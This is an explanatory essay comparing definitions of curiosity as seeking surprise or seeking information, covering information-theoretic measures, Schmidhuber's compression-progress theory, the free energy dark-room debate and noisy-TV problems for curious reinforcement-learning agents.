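# Whether curiosity should be defined as seeking information or seeking surprise

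## What surprise, novelty, information gain and learning progress measure

Curiosity is the desire of humans and other animals to explore what they do not know, even when exploring brings no evident benefit. Psychologists have studied it since the late nineteenth century, and computer scientists now build versions of it into programs that must explore unfamiliar environments on their own, but researchers have not agreed on a definition. In their 2023 review *Curiosity-driven exploration*, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues found only a growing consensus that curious behaviour involves seeking or reacting to information and does not aim at completing a task.

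A curious agent, meaning any person, animal or program that observes and acts, might seek surprise or information. If it seeks surprise, it goes where its predictions fail. If it seeks information, it goes where it can expect to learn. These are usually the same places, because agents learn from failed predictions, but they can differ when outcomes are random. Nobody can reliably predict the flips of a fair coin, yet someone who already knows the coin is fair learns nothing about it by flipping it again. The example raises the questions of whether curiosity, properly described, draws an agent to such a coin, and whether an engineer should build an agent that goes to it.

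### Where the question arises for machines

Engineers face the question in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program observes the state of its environment, such as its position in a maze, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. It learns by adjusting its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to get more reward. This is difficult when reward is sparse. If a maze has a single prize at the far end, an untrained program may wander for thousands of steps without receiving any reward, and until it does, it has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

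A common remedy is a second reward that the agent generates for itself. Extrinsic reward comes from the task, while intrinsic reward comes from some feature of the agent's own experience, such as how unexpected it was. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey, illustrates the difference with two students doing their mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. The simplest scheme adds the two rewards:

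total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much exploring is worth relative to the task. Other schemes learn separately from each reward and combine the results only when choosing an action. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) models human explorers this way. Both approaches require choosing a formula for the intrinsic term.

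### The candidate measures

Suppose the agent has a world model, the part of it that predicts what will follow from its actions, and suppose the model gives probability p(x) to each thing x that the agent might observe next. The surprisal of what then happens is

surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x)

An event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprisal, an event with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a certainty carries none. Before looking, the agent can average over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability. This expected surprisal is the entropy:

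H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Surprisal depends on the observer's model as well as the event. A solar eclipse has high surprisal for someone without an almanac and almost none for an astronomer.

Many artificial agents produce a single guess x̂, such as a predicted image, instead of a full set of probabilities. Their designers then use prediction error, typically the squared distance between guess and observation:

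prediction error = ‖x − x̂‖²

Under some conditions, prediction error and surprisal rank events in the same order. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) puts eighteen definitions of surprise into one mathematical framework and proves under what conditions they rank events identically. If the model's uncertainty is a bell curve of the same fixed width in every direction, surprisal is squared error multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. For a list of discrete outcomes, the "state prediction error" 1 − p(x) also rises and falls with surprisal. In these cases, prediction error has the same faults as surprisal when used as a goal.

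Novelty leaves prediction out and counts. If an agent has met state s on N(s) of its t steps so far, one measure is

novelty(s) = −log₂ (N(s) / t)

with a small correction so that states it has never met do not score infinity. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, draw the line between memory and prediction: detecting novelty means checking whether a thing has come up before, while detecting surprise means comparing it with an expectation. In their review, Modirshanechi and colleagues give a pair of letter sequences that pulls the two apart. In the repeating sequence AAABAAAB…, a quarter of the letters are B. The same holds, in the long run, for a random sequence that draws B with probability 25%. B is equally rare in both, and scores 2 bits of novelty on the formula above. But once a listener has caught the pattern, each B in the repeating sequence arrives on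 cue with no surprisal at all, while each B in the random sequence goes on carrying 2 bits.

Information gain concerns what an observation does to the agent's beliefs. Let θ stand for whatever the agent is unsure of, such as the bias of a coin. Let p(θ) be its belief before observing x, and p(θ|x) its belief afterwards. Then

information gain(x) = Σ p(θ|x) log₂ [ p(θ|x) / p(θ) ]

where the sum, or integral, runs over all values of θ. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when an observation leaves beliefs as they were.

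The terminology can be misleading. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who used this divergence to study visual attention, named it "Bayesian surprise", so a writer who says that curiosity seeks Bayesian surprise is defining it as seeking information. Some neuroscientists more helpfully distinguish "puzzlement" measures from "enlightenment" measures, a division that Modirshanechi and colleagues adopt and refine in their taxonomy. Surprisal and prediction error measure puzzlement, and information gain measures enlightenment. Ordinary judgements of unpredictability seem to be closer to puzzlement. In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, listeners' ratings of how unpredictable a sequence sounded matched an approximation to surprisal well and Bayesian surprise much less well, although a different implementation of Bayesian surprise might have done better.

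Learning progress compares the agent with its earlier self. If its average prediction error was E(t − k) some k steps ago and is E(t) now, then

learning progress = E(t − k) − E(t)

A variant replaces error with the length, in bits, of the agent's description of its past observations, and counts the bits saved when the model improves. The measure uses subtraction because the noise floor, the error that remains once the agent has learned everything learnable, appears in both terms and cancels.

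### Expected surprisal is noise plus information

A short calculation ties surprisal to information gain. Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, implies that for every value of θ the agent has not ruled out

p(x) = p(x|θ) p(θ) / p(θ|x)

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

−log₂ p(x) = log₂ [ p(θ|x) / p(θ) ] − log₂ p(x|θ)

The left side does not depend on θ, so it stays the same if one averages the right side over the new beliefs p(θ|x). The first term on the right then becomes the information gain. The second becomes the surprisal that x would still have carried, on average, for somebody who knew θ. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, a 2025 paper on feelings such as curiosity, uses this version of the identity, for a single observation. Averaging once more, over all the observations that the agent thinks possible, yields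 the identity behind the whole dispute:

H(X) = E[H(X|θ)] + I(X;θ)

expected surprisal = expected noise + expected information gain

E is an average over the agent's current beliefs about θ. I(X;θ) is the mutual information between the observation and θ, also called the expected information gain.

Researchers call the noise term aleatoric uncertainty and the information term epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the learner's ignorance, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard in several branches of machine learning. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) interprets the epistemic term as the drop in uncertainty about the outcome that would follow from knowing θ. The same number therefore measures both how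 much the next observation should teach the agent about θ and how much better the agent would predict that observation if it already knew θ.

For discrete observations, neither part of the single-observation identity can be negative, so the information an observation yields, in bits, never exceeds its surprisal. Proponents of surprise are therefore right that an agent cannot learn anything from an event it fully expected. But the agent may also learn nothing from a surprising event, because the surprisal may all be noise.

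In active learning, a program chooses the examples it will learn from. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) computes expected information gain as H(X) − E[H(X|θ)]. This requires only the entropies of possible answers, so the program doesn't have to recalculate its beliefs for every answer it might receive. The value is high for questions on which each hypothesis gives a confident answer but the hypotheses disagree, leaving the model as a whole unsure. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations that a program maximising H(X) alone can keep querying regions where the answers are noisy.

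### Three coins

Suppose an agent is about to flip one of three coins. It knows that the fair coin is fair. It knows nothing about the mystery coin's bias, and treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). It knows that the trick coin has either two heads or two tails, and considers each equally likely. The agent's probability of heads is 1/2 for all three coins, so the first flip carries exactly 1 bit of surprisal whichever coin it is and however it lands. The prediction error is also the same for all three.

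The identity does separate them. The fair coin's θ is already known, so its whole bit is noise. For the mystery coin, the average entropy over every possible bias is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits. That part is noise, and the remaining 0.28 bits are information. A two-headed coin has no noise, so the trick coin's whole bit is information.

| | Fair coin | Mystery coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|---|
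| Surprisal of the first flip | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected noise | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| Expected information gain, first flip | 0 bits | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected information gain, later | 0 bits | 0.007 bits after 100 evenly split flips | 0 bits from the second flip |

If 100 flips of the mystery coin split evenly between heads and tails, the agent still expects 1 bit of surprisal from the next flip but only about 0.007 bits of information about the coin's bias. The 100 flips produced 103 bits of surprisal in total, but the agent's final beliefs about the bias differ from its initial ones by only 2.3 bits, and the other 100.7 bits were noise.

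If the agent can choose a coin at every step, its choices depend on its intrinsic reward. An agent that maximises surprisal has no preference at first, because every coin has an expected surprisal of one bit. After one flip, the trick coin's outcome is certain and gives no further reward. After one flip of the mystery coin, the agent expects the same result again with probability two-thirds, and expected surprisal falls to 0.92 bits. Only the fair coin guarantees a full bit on every flip, so the agent settles on it, even though it had nothing to learn from that coin from the start.

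An agent that seeks novelty, measured by how often it has flipped each coin, rotates among the three coins. Each flip makes a coin more familiar relative to the others, whether or not there was anything to learn from it, so the agent flips a different coin next. Each coin gets about a third of the flips and its novelty stays at about 1.6 bits, so the agent keeps flipping all of them, including the fair coin.

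An agent that seeks information gain never has a reason to flip the fair coin. It flips the trick coin once, then moves on to the mystery coin. After n flips of the mystery coin, the expected gain from the next flip is roughly 0.72/n bits, so if flipping takes even a little effort, the agent will eventually stop.

Learning progress leads to nearly the same choices as information gain. One flip of the trick coin cuts the agent's expected surprisal from 1 bit to zero. Progress on the mystery coin depends on its actual bias. If it lands heads nine times in ten, expected surprisal falls from 1 bit to 0.47 as the agent learns the bias. If it is fair, the agent's opening forecast of 1/2 was already right. The first flip then makes its forecasts worse (1.08 bits per flip on average), and further flips bring them back to where they started. After 100 flips split evenly between heads and tails, the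 agent is much surer of the bias but predicts no better than it did at the beginning. Researchers often group information gain with learning progress, and for most purposes they can, but information gain measures how much more certain the agent becomes, while learning progress measures how much its predictions improve.

All this assumes that the agent knows which coin is which. An agent that meets a fair coin without knowing it is fair is in the same position as an agent with the mystery coin, and will find it informative for a while. An exercise for students in Lausanne, EPFL's *Intrinsically motivated exploration*, works out how the interest dies. The agent estimates probabilities from counts, and the exercise measures information gain as the total change in those estimates instead of by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After n earlier trials this comes to

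information gain = 2 × (1 − p(x)) / (n + c + 1)

where c is a fixed constant. The bracket in the numerator is the state prediction error. Under randomness it never settles at zero, but n grows without limit, so the same error shifts the estimates less and less and the information gain vanishes. By the same reasoning a screen of white noise should lose its hold on an agent that seeks information.

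### How far to trust the split

The direction of the divergence matters because only the divergence of new beliefs from old averages to the mutual information in the identity. The taxonomy by Modirshanechi and colleagues defines Bayesian surprise in the opposite direction, with the old beliefs first. By that definition, the first flip of the trick coin has infinite Bayesian surprise, because it rules out a possibility to which the old beliefs gave even odds.

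Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) make a more general criticism in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They accept the mathematics but argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance. An agent with a trick coin has ruled out all but two biases, so it knows much more than an agent with a mystery coin, yet its epistemic score is higher, at 1 bit against 0.28. They seem right about the word "ignorance", but this matters little for curiosity, because an agent choosing what to flip needs to know how much it will learn, and one flip of the trick coin will reveal its bias.

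Their other objection is stronger. The 0.72 bits of noise in the mystery coin is the agent's own estimate, and the real coin could have any amount of noise from 0 to 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing shares of their data, from 1% to 100%. In three cases out of four, the estimated aleatoric part started high and then fell, although by definition more data should not reduce it. If its model is poor, an agent that subtracts its estimate of the noise from surprisal can dismiss as random something it could have learned, or the reverse.

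### Aim, trigger and reward

Even a perfect split would not settle how to define curiosity, because "define" runs three questions together.

One question is what curiosity aims at, meaning what would satisfy the agent. The evidence comes from choices, especially what people and animals pick when they can foresee what each option will show them, and at what point they stop. Theorists who define curiosity as seeking information are mostly describing this aim. *Decision, Inference, and Information*, a 2025 paper, describes curiosity as a drive to resolve uncertainty and recounts how researchers formalised it as maximising expected information gain.

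Surprise may explain what triggers curiosity but not what curiosity aims at. For example, a loud bang in the next room can start an inquiry whose aim is to find out what fell. Across many species, a novel or surprising stimulus makes an animal turn and inspect it almost at once, and the response fades after a few exposures. Surprisal could be the trigger because the agent can compute it as soon as the observation arrives. Information gain is a poor candidate because, as Barto and colleagues point out, Bayesian surprise results from learning and is available only after the update, so it can hardly be what starts the learning.

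Engineers judge a reward by what a machine achieves with it, so a crude formula may do well. In lecture notes, Modirshanechi (2023) reports a theorem of Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman about a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is how often the agent has tried an action in a given state. With high probability, an agent with that bonus makes nearly optimal choices on most steps. A bonus proportional to 1/n carries no such guarantee. Neither formula includes beliefs or learning, but a designer who wants the agent to learn may still prefer to reward something easy to count.

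Modirshanechi and colleagues review a family of theories in which natural selection shaped animals' internal rewards as rough stand-ins for survival, though they add that such theories are hard to test. On that view, an animal could pursue surprise because surprise usually led to something worth knowing in the places where its ancestors lived. When a surprise-seeking program gets stuck on noise, that is direct evidence about which reward to give a machine, but it is evidence about what human curiosity aims at only if people do not get stuck in the same way.

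## The white-noise screen and the dark room

A robot with a camera could spend its life in front of a television showing static, or it could spend it in a dark room. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the first curious programs, thinks both lives would be equally dull, and his definition of curiosity rests on the reason why. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the argument in one short paragraph. Step by step, it runs:

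1. A screen of white noise carries as much information, in Shannon's sense, as any screen can. If it has 10,000 pixels and each is black or white at random, every frame carries 10,000 bits of surprisal, however long the robot has been watching.
2. White noise is boring.
3. A dark room carries almost no information. The robot soon predicts every frame.
4. A dark room is boring too.
5. So interest does not simply rise with the amount of information, and it does not simply fall with it either.
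6. What the noise and the dark have in common is that the robot cannot improve its description of either. No description of the noise is shorter than the noise itself, and the robot's description of the dark is already about as short as it can be.
7. So data are interesting while the observer's description of them is getting shorter, and the faster it shortens, the more interesting they are.

Steps 1 and 3 are mathematics, and step 5 follows from the four before it. Step 7 is a proposed explanation that doesn't strictly follow from anything, and an obvious rival is that interest peaks at an intermediate amount of information. Schmidhuber mentions earlier writers on aesthetics who looked for an ideal ratio of expected to unexpected, and replies that his own measure doesn't need one. A small change to his example is a stronger objection to the rival. If the right half of the screen is switched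 off while the left half still shows static, the screen carries 5,000 bits per frame, halfway between the two extremes, but is no more interesting than before. Switching off more or fewer pixels gives any other amount of information between the extremes, and none of these screens is interesting either.

The premises about boredom are harder to check. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) had used the same two scenes to argue about what a designer should reward, which needs no such premises. An agent rewarded for compressible data can stay in the dark room, and an agent rewarded for Shannon information can sit in front of the static, but neither learns anything. The argument seems sound as advice to engineers.

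In 2008, the evidence that the argument applied to people was anecdotal. Schmidhuber observes that someone choosing a song avoids both the one they have just heard ten times in a row and the strange new one whose rhythm makes no sense to them. When he taught himself to juggle in front of a mirror, he noticed that he grinned whenever he improved. He proposed an experiment in which people would learn to anticipate sequences and rate how rewarding they found it, to test whether the reward is strongest when their predictions are improving fastest. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel, who defends defining curiosity as seeking surprise, draws a different lesson from the white-noise screen.

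### Compression progress

Suppose p is the program an agent uses to compress its experience, h is everything it has observed so far, and L(p, h) is the length in bits of the description of h that p produces. From one step to the next, the agent observes something new and may improve its program. Schmidhuber's curiosity reward is the number of bits that the improvement saves:

reward(t + 1) = L(p(t), h(t + 1)) − L(p(t + 1), h(t + 1))

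In a simple example, the agent watches a single pixel for 1,000 steps and records each step as one bit. If the pixel is lit at random half the time, the agent cannot shorten the 1,000-bit record. If it is lit at random on a quarter of the steps, an agent that learns this can use shorter codes for the more common sequences. This cuts the record to about 811 bits and gives a reward of about 189, after which no further reward is possible.

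Suppose the pixel was lit on exactly every fourth step. The agent can earn the same 189 bits by learning how often it was lit. If it then notices the rhythm, it can replace the whole record with an instruction to repeat "dark, dark, dark, lit" 250 times. If the instruction takes 50 bits, the agent earns another 761. The agent earns very little from a pixel that is always dark, because it learns the rule after a few steps, when there is hardly any record to shorten.

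Schmidhuber calls an unusually large gain in compression a discovery. His example is the law of gravity, a few symbols that shorten the record of every observed falling apple.

Both programs in the formula have to compress the same history. If we compared the agent's error now with its error a minute ago, an agent that turned from the static to a dark wall would show a sharp drop in error without having learned anything. The description also has to include the program itself. Otherwise, a program could reproduce the history perfectly by storing all of it, without finding any regularity, as Schmidhuber (2010) points out in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*. One variant of L adds the logarithm of the program's running time, so that halving the time reduces L as much as saving one bit.

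In practice, all this has to be approximated. No general method finds the shortest description of arbitrary data, and testing every new program on all past observations takes longer as they accumulate. The systems Schmidhuber built used only part of the observation history. Whether data counts as noise also depends on the compressor, since no simple statistical learner could compress the digits of π, although a short program generates them.

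It is also not obvious how an agent could seek compression progress, since the progress exists only once the agent has learned something. Schmidhuber answers with an example of an environment that contains red boxes and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds a generator of white noise. After opening a few of each, the agent can learn to expect progress from red boxes it has never opened. It then only needs a policy of opening the next unopened red box.

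An agent rewarded for surprisal would settle at a blue box, just as it would on the fair coin, and an agent that seeks novelty would open boxes of both colours. The colours make things easy for the progress-seeker, though. If all the boxes were grey, it would have to open each one and watch for a while, and even then it might mistake a difficult pattern for noise.

### From error to improvement

Schmidhuber reached this position by finding a fault in his own earlier work. His first curious controller, from 1990, got its reward from its world model's prediction errors. As *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explains, the controller therefore learns to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. The model learns from those situations, so its errors shrink and the reward shrinks with them, until the controller gets "bored" and moves on to something that the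 model still can't predict.

This works as long as the model improves. In a world that is partly random, some of its errors never shrink, and the controller keeps collecting reward for them. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, concedes that the 1990 design had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a predictor with a high error will get better. He adds that the assumption also fails when the predictor has too little computing power, because it will keep making errors even if the world is perfectly regular.

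Schmidhuber's 1991 paper raises a related problem. A sensible learner would start with the parts of an environment that are easy to learn, but prediction error doesn't identify them, because it measures how wrong the model is now and not how quickly it could improve. Schmidhuber therefore defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment", and has the agent learn to predict the effects of its own further learning.

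The system has four parts. A world model M predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A confidence module C receives the same input as M and predicts how large M's error will be. An evaluation module Q estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, and a controller A chooses what to do. At every time step:

1. A chooses the action that Q rates highest, or sometimes the system substitutes a random one.
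2. M predicts what will happen. The agent acts and observes the result.
3. The system adjusts M to predict better in similar situations, and adjusts C towards the error that M has just made.
4. The agent receives a reward equal to the fall in C's estimate for that same situation and action, plus any extrinsic reward.
5. The system updates Q, and adjusts A to favour the action with the highest value.

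In symbols, the reward is

r = extrinsic reward + (C before adjustment − C after adjustment)

and the update to Q follows Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins had published two years earlier. Its standard form is

Q(x, a) ← (1 − β) Q(x, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(x′, b) ]

where x is the current situation, a the action, x′ the situation that results, and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. The learning rate β sets how far each experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Because each situation inherits value from the ones it leads to, the agent will cross ground it already knows in order to reach a place where it expects to learn.

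Suppose the environment responds to some action with 0 or 1 at random. M does best by predicting 0.5, and is then wrong by 0.5 every time. Once C learns to predict an error of 0.5, its estimate hardly moves, so the reward is about zero, whereas the 1990 controller would have kept earning 0.5 each time. More generally, if C keeps a separate estimate for each situation and action, the successive changes in any one estimate add up to its first value minus its last, so an agent can't draw endless reward from them, whatever the environment does.

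The limit holds only because the reward can be negative. On noisy data, the measured error rises and falls by chance, so the penalties for rises have to cancel the rewards for falls. cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, a hobbyist reconstruction of the 1991 idea with a simpler reward, rewards only the falls. In one run of 5,000 steps, its agent made 43% of its visits to a region with learnable structure, 33% to a region of pure noise and 24% to a region that was easy to memorise. The memorised region soon gave no reward, so the agent must have kept visiting it by chance, and much of the noise region's share must have come from chance visits too. The rest of that share came from false progress.

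Schmidhuber also described a version without C. In it, a network predicts how M's output will change as a result of learning, and the reward is the size of the predicted change. Noise pushes M's output up on some occasions and down on others, so the average change is close to zero. The network learns to predict roughly that average, so noise earns almost no reward. If the reward were based on the average size of the changes instead, every fluctuation would add to it, regardless of direction.

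### The hundred-state experiment

Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the experiments. The agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states. The world reacted partly at random and partly by fixed rules, and M had to predict its reactions. All four modules were neural networks. The measure of success was the sum of M's squared errors on the deterministic reactions alone, which was sensible because no learner could have reduced the error on the random ones. With the curiosity reward, this sum fell up to 10 times faster than with random search. Schmidhuber explains that the agent soon found the states where M could still improve and concentrated on them, while random search spent much of its time in states where M could learn nothing.

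The paper's main claim is that when the world is partly random, an agent should be rewarded for improvement, not error. The experiment didn't test this claim, because random search was the only competitor. To test it, Schmidhuber would have needed to run his 1990 controller, which was rewarded for error, in the same world. That controller would probably have done badly, perhaps worse than random search, because it would have lingered in the random states, which the score ignored.

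Schmidhuber also did not compare his agent with one that explores systematically. His paper mentions a method of Richard Sutton's in which the probability of an experiment depends on how long ago the agent last tried it. In a world of only 100 states, visiting each state in turn might have worked quite well. The tenfold speed-up, which is the best result and not an average, is good evidence that choosing where to learn works better than wandering at random, but it does not show whether learning progress is the best basis for the choice.

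Schmidhuber soon moved from error to probabilities. In 1995, he, Jan Storck and Sepp Hochreiter set the reward to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's predictions before and after each observation, ten years before Itti and Baldi published on "Bayesian surprise". The example of television static seems to date from about the same time, since Barto and colleagues cite the 1995 paper among their sources for what they call the usual example. Others have since devised more ways to measure learning progress.

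### Minds that minimise surprise

For Schmidhuber, the dark room shows what goes wrong if an agent gets reward for predictable data. According to one influential theory, real minds are after something very like predictable data. The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, holds that living things persist by avoiding surprise. More exactly, they keep down a quantity called free energy:

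free energy = −log₂ p(x|m) + D[ q(θ) ‖ p(θ|x, m) ]

Here x is what the organism senses, m is its model of the world, and q(θ) is its working belief about the hidden causes θ of what it senses. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. An organism can reduce free energy through perception, which shrinks D by bringing its beliefs closer to what the evidence supports. It can also act to sense things its model makes probable, which lowers surprisal.

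If organisms act to minimize surprise, they ought to find a dark, quiet corner and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection in the form of a dialogue, in which Thornton speaks for information theory, Friston for physics and Clark for philosophy. Thornton presents it as a dilemma. If the probability of a sensation is how often it occurs, the theory makes the definite but false prediction that animals will head for the nearest dark room. If the probability depends on how the animal interprets its surroundings, and the theory allows any interpretation, then the theory fits any behavior and is true by definition.

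Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. The entropy of the signals in a dark room, H(s), is low, but the organism minimises their average surprisal under its own model, H(s|m). Most animals have evolved models that predict a rich and changing world, so they are surprised to find themselves in the dark and leave. Cave-dwelling species have different models and stay. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, a later defence, calls the problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means. It also gives hunger and thirst as examples, saying that natural selection has given animals a prior belief that their blood sugar won't run low.

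For example, suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 1% to being in the dark and divides the other 99% evenly among 32 scenes the animal might find outside. Darkness then has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, and each outdoor scene has about 5.0. The animal lowers its surprisal by going out, even though it can predict exactly what it will see if it stays.

But suppose there are 200 scenes outside. Each has a surprisal of about 7.7 bits, more than darkness has, so the animal should stay in. The reply works only if darkness is less probable than each particular thing the animal might see, not just less probable than light. This is a strong condition, because the outside world contains an enormous number of possible scenes. A defender could say that the relevant expectations concern broad conditions, such as being fed or being able to see, rather than individual scenes. That seems reasonable,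 but it makes the outcome depend on how finely the theorist divides up experience.

Thornton makes a similar complaint with four imaginary robot cameras at a football ground. All of them minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. Each receives an image with a pink blob in the corner. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob. The second assigns blobs a high probability and does nothing. The third expects texture everywhere, so it moves away to find a tartan flag to look at. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that natural selection, or a designer, would keep whichever camera had the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that this requires someone to specify the camera's job and the period over which to take the average. Friston accepts that his argument is tautological and compares it to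 natural selection, where the fit are those that survive.

In 2020 Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the dark-room objection, and Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that goals are predictions that the brain holds with high precision. Some of these predictions are innate, such as those that keep the body healthy, and others come from habit or from other people. Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* summarises the idea as agents optimistically predicting full bellies and then acting to make the prediction come true. Even sympathetic writers find this optimism puzzling. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which dismisses the dark-room problem, points out that an animal adapted to dark rooms would be just as optimistic about sitting in one. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*,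 a review of the textbook of that name, Lundh (2026) also thinks the objection misses its target. But Lundh doubts that simple organisms such as bacteria have beliefs about what is likely, and insists that prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions.

If "the animal expects a stimulating world" just means that it is built to seek stimulation, the reply allows for curiosity but doesn't explain it. A model that predicts light gives an animal a reason to leave the dark, but no reason to prefer an unfamiliar street to the one it walks down every day. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* in effect admits this, because it treats why animals avoid impoverished places and why they actively explore new ones as separate questions.

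### The information term

Friston and others have a second reply, which deals with exploration directly. An organism that plans ahead must evaluate observations that it hasn't made yet, and for this it uses a quantity called expected free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) rearranges it into expected value and expected information gain. In simplified form:

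expected free energy = −(expected value + expected information gain)

Expected value is the average log-probability that the organism's model gives to what it would observe, so it is high when the organism expects what it prefers. For the animal with 200 possible scenes outside, going out still carries an average surprisal of 7.7 bits, but the animal also gains 7.6 bits of information by learning which scene is there. The expected free energy of going out is therefore close to zero, compared with 6.6 bits for staying in the dark and learning nothing, so the animal goes out. In a passage that Lundh quotes, Friston and colleagues say that the first thing anyone does on entering a dark room is turn on the lights, because doing so resolves uncertainty.

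This solves the problem by having the animal seek information. Whether that concedes the critics' point depends on whether the information term follows from minimising surprise or is added to it. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020), a reply to Sun and Firestone, says that it follows: minimising prediction error in the long term "naturally prescribes" the curious actions that lead out of dark rooms.

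There is strong reason to doubt that minimising surprise can produce curiosity. Expected surprisal is noise plus information, so an agent that minimises it has to keep both low. It will avoid the static because of the noise and a library because of the information. Surprise-seekers and surprise-avoiders both go wrong because surprisal combines the two. To make a surprise-minimising agent curious, the theorist has to reverse the sign of the information term.

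Beren Millidge, who co-signed the letter to Sun and Firestone, reached much the same conclusion with colleagues that year. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), they extend ordinary free energy into the future in what they consider the more natural way, and find that the result "actively discourages information-seeking behaviour". The usual expected free energy differs from it by exactly the expected information gain. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), argues more formally that any free energy of the future should be a divergence between the agent's beliefs and its model of future states, and should bound the probability of future observations. Ordinary free energy does the equivalent for the present, but the thesis argues that expected free energy doesn't meet these conditions.

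*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* starts instead from the principle that an agent should bring the future it expects into line with the future it desires. This does yield an information term. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) works out the details for an agent that maximises expected information gain while keeping the observations it expects close to those it prefers. Such an agent has a principled reason to explore, but that reason no longer comes from a principle of avoiding surprise.

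On curiosity, the reply concedes the point. The appeal to prior expectations may well keep the free energy principle from predicting that people will sit in the dark, and Seth and colleagues would in any case judge the principle by the testable hypotheses it generates, not by attempts to prove or falsify it. But its defenders explain why an animal explores by appealing to information gain, which Schmidhuber's 1995 system also used.

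They do count more things as information than he does. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* splits the information term into what the agent learns about the present state of the world and what it learns about the parameters of its model, which describe how the world works. Somebody who looks at a fair coin after it has landed learns which way up it is, but nothing about how coins behave. Similarly, if an agent's model treats each pattern of static on the screen as a state of the world to be discovered, every frame is informative and the agent may keep watching. Compression progress gives no reward for that, because knowing the last frame doesn't shorten the description of the next.

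## The television in the maze

The television showing static was only a thought experiment for more than twenty years. In 2018, researchers from OpenAI, Berkeley and Edinburgh put a television in a simulated maze, gave a curious agent a way to change the channel, and measured whether it still reached the goal. Later agents cope better with noise than those of 2017 and 2018, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration around such televisions an open problem. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) raises the same problem in discussing agents built on language models.

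### Leaves in a breeze

An agent that sees through a camera has much more to predict than Schmidhuber's agent had in its world of 100 states. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) imagine such an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Breezes are hard to model, so the agent cannot predict where each leaf will appear in the next image. If its reward is the error in its predicted pixels, it will watch the leaves indefinitely, although their movement does not affect it. Pathak and colleagues knew of Schmidhuber's remedy of rewarding learning progress, but thought that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure that progress. They kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent predicts.

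They sort the things that can change an agent's view into three kinds: things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), and things that do neither, such as the leaves. They wanted the agent to predict the first two kinds and ignore the leaves. Their design, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, works as follows:

1. A neural network called the encoder turns the current image s(t) into a list of numbers, the features φ(s(t)). The agent takes an action a(t), and the encoder does the same with the next image.
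2. An inverse model receives both lists of features and guesses which action the agent took. Training adjusts the inverse model and the encoder together so that the guesses improve.
3. A forward model receives φ(s(t)) and the action, and predicts φ(s(t+1)).
4. The agent's intrinsic reward is the forward model's error, scaled by a constant η:

reward = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s(t+1)) − φ(s(t+1))‖²

If a wall slides toward the right of the image, the agent probably turned left, so the encoder needs to record where the walls are. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so their positions don't help predict the action, and training doesn't push the encoder to record them. If the leaves aren't in the features, the forward model doesn't predict them, and the agent can't get a reward for errors in predicting them.

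The guessing task also keeps the encoder from giving every image the same features. An encoder trained only to reduce the forward model's error could do this, which would bring the error to zero everywhere and leave the agent with no curiosity.

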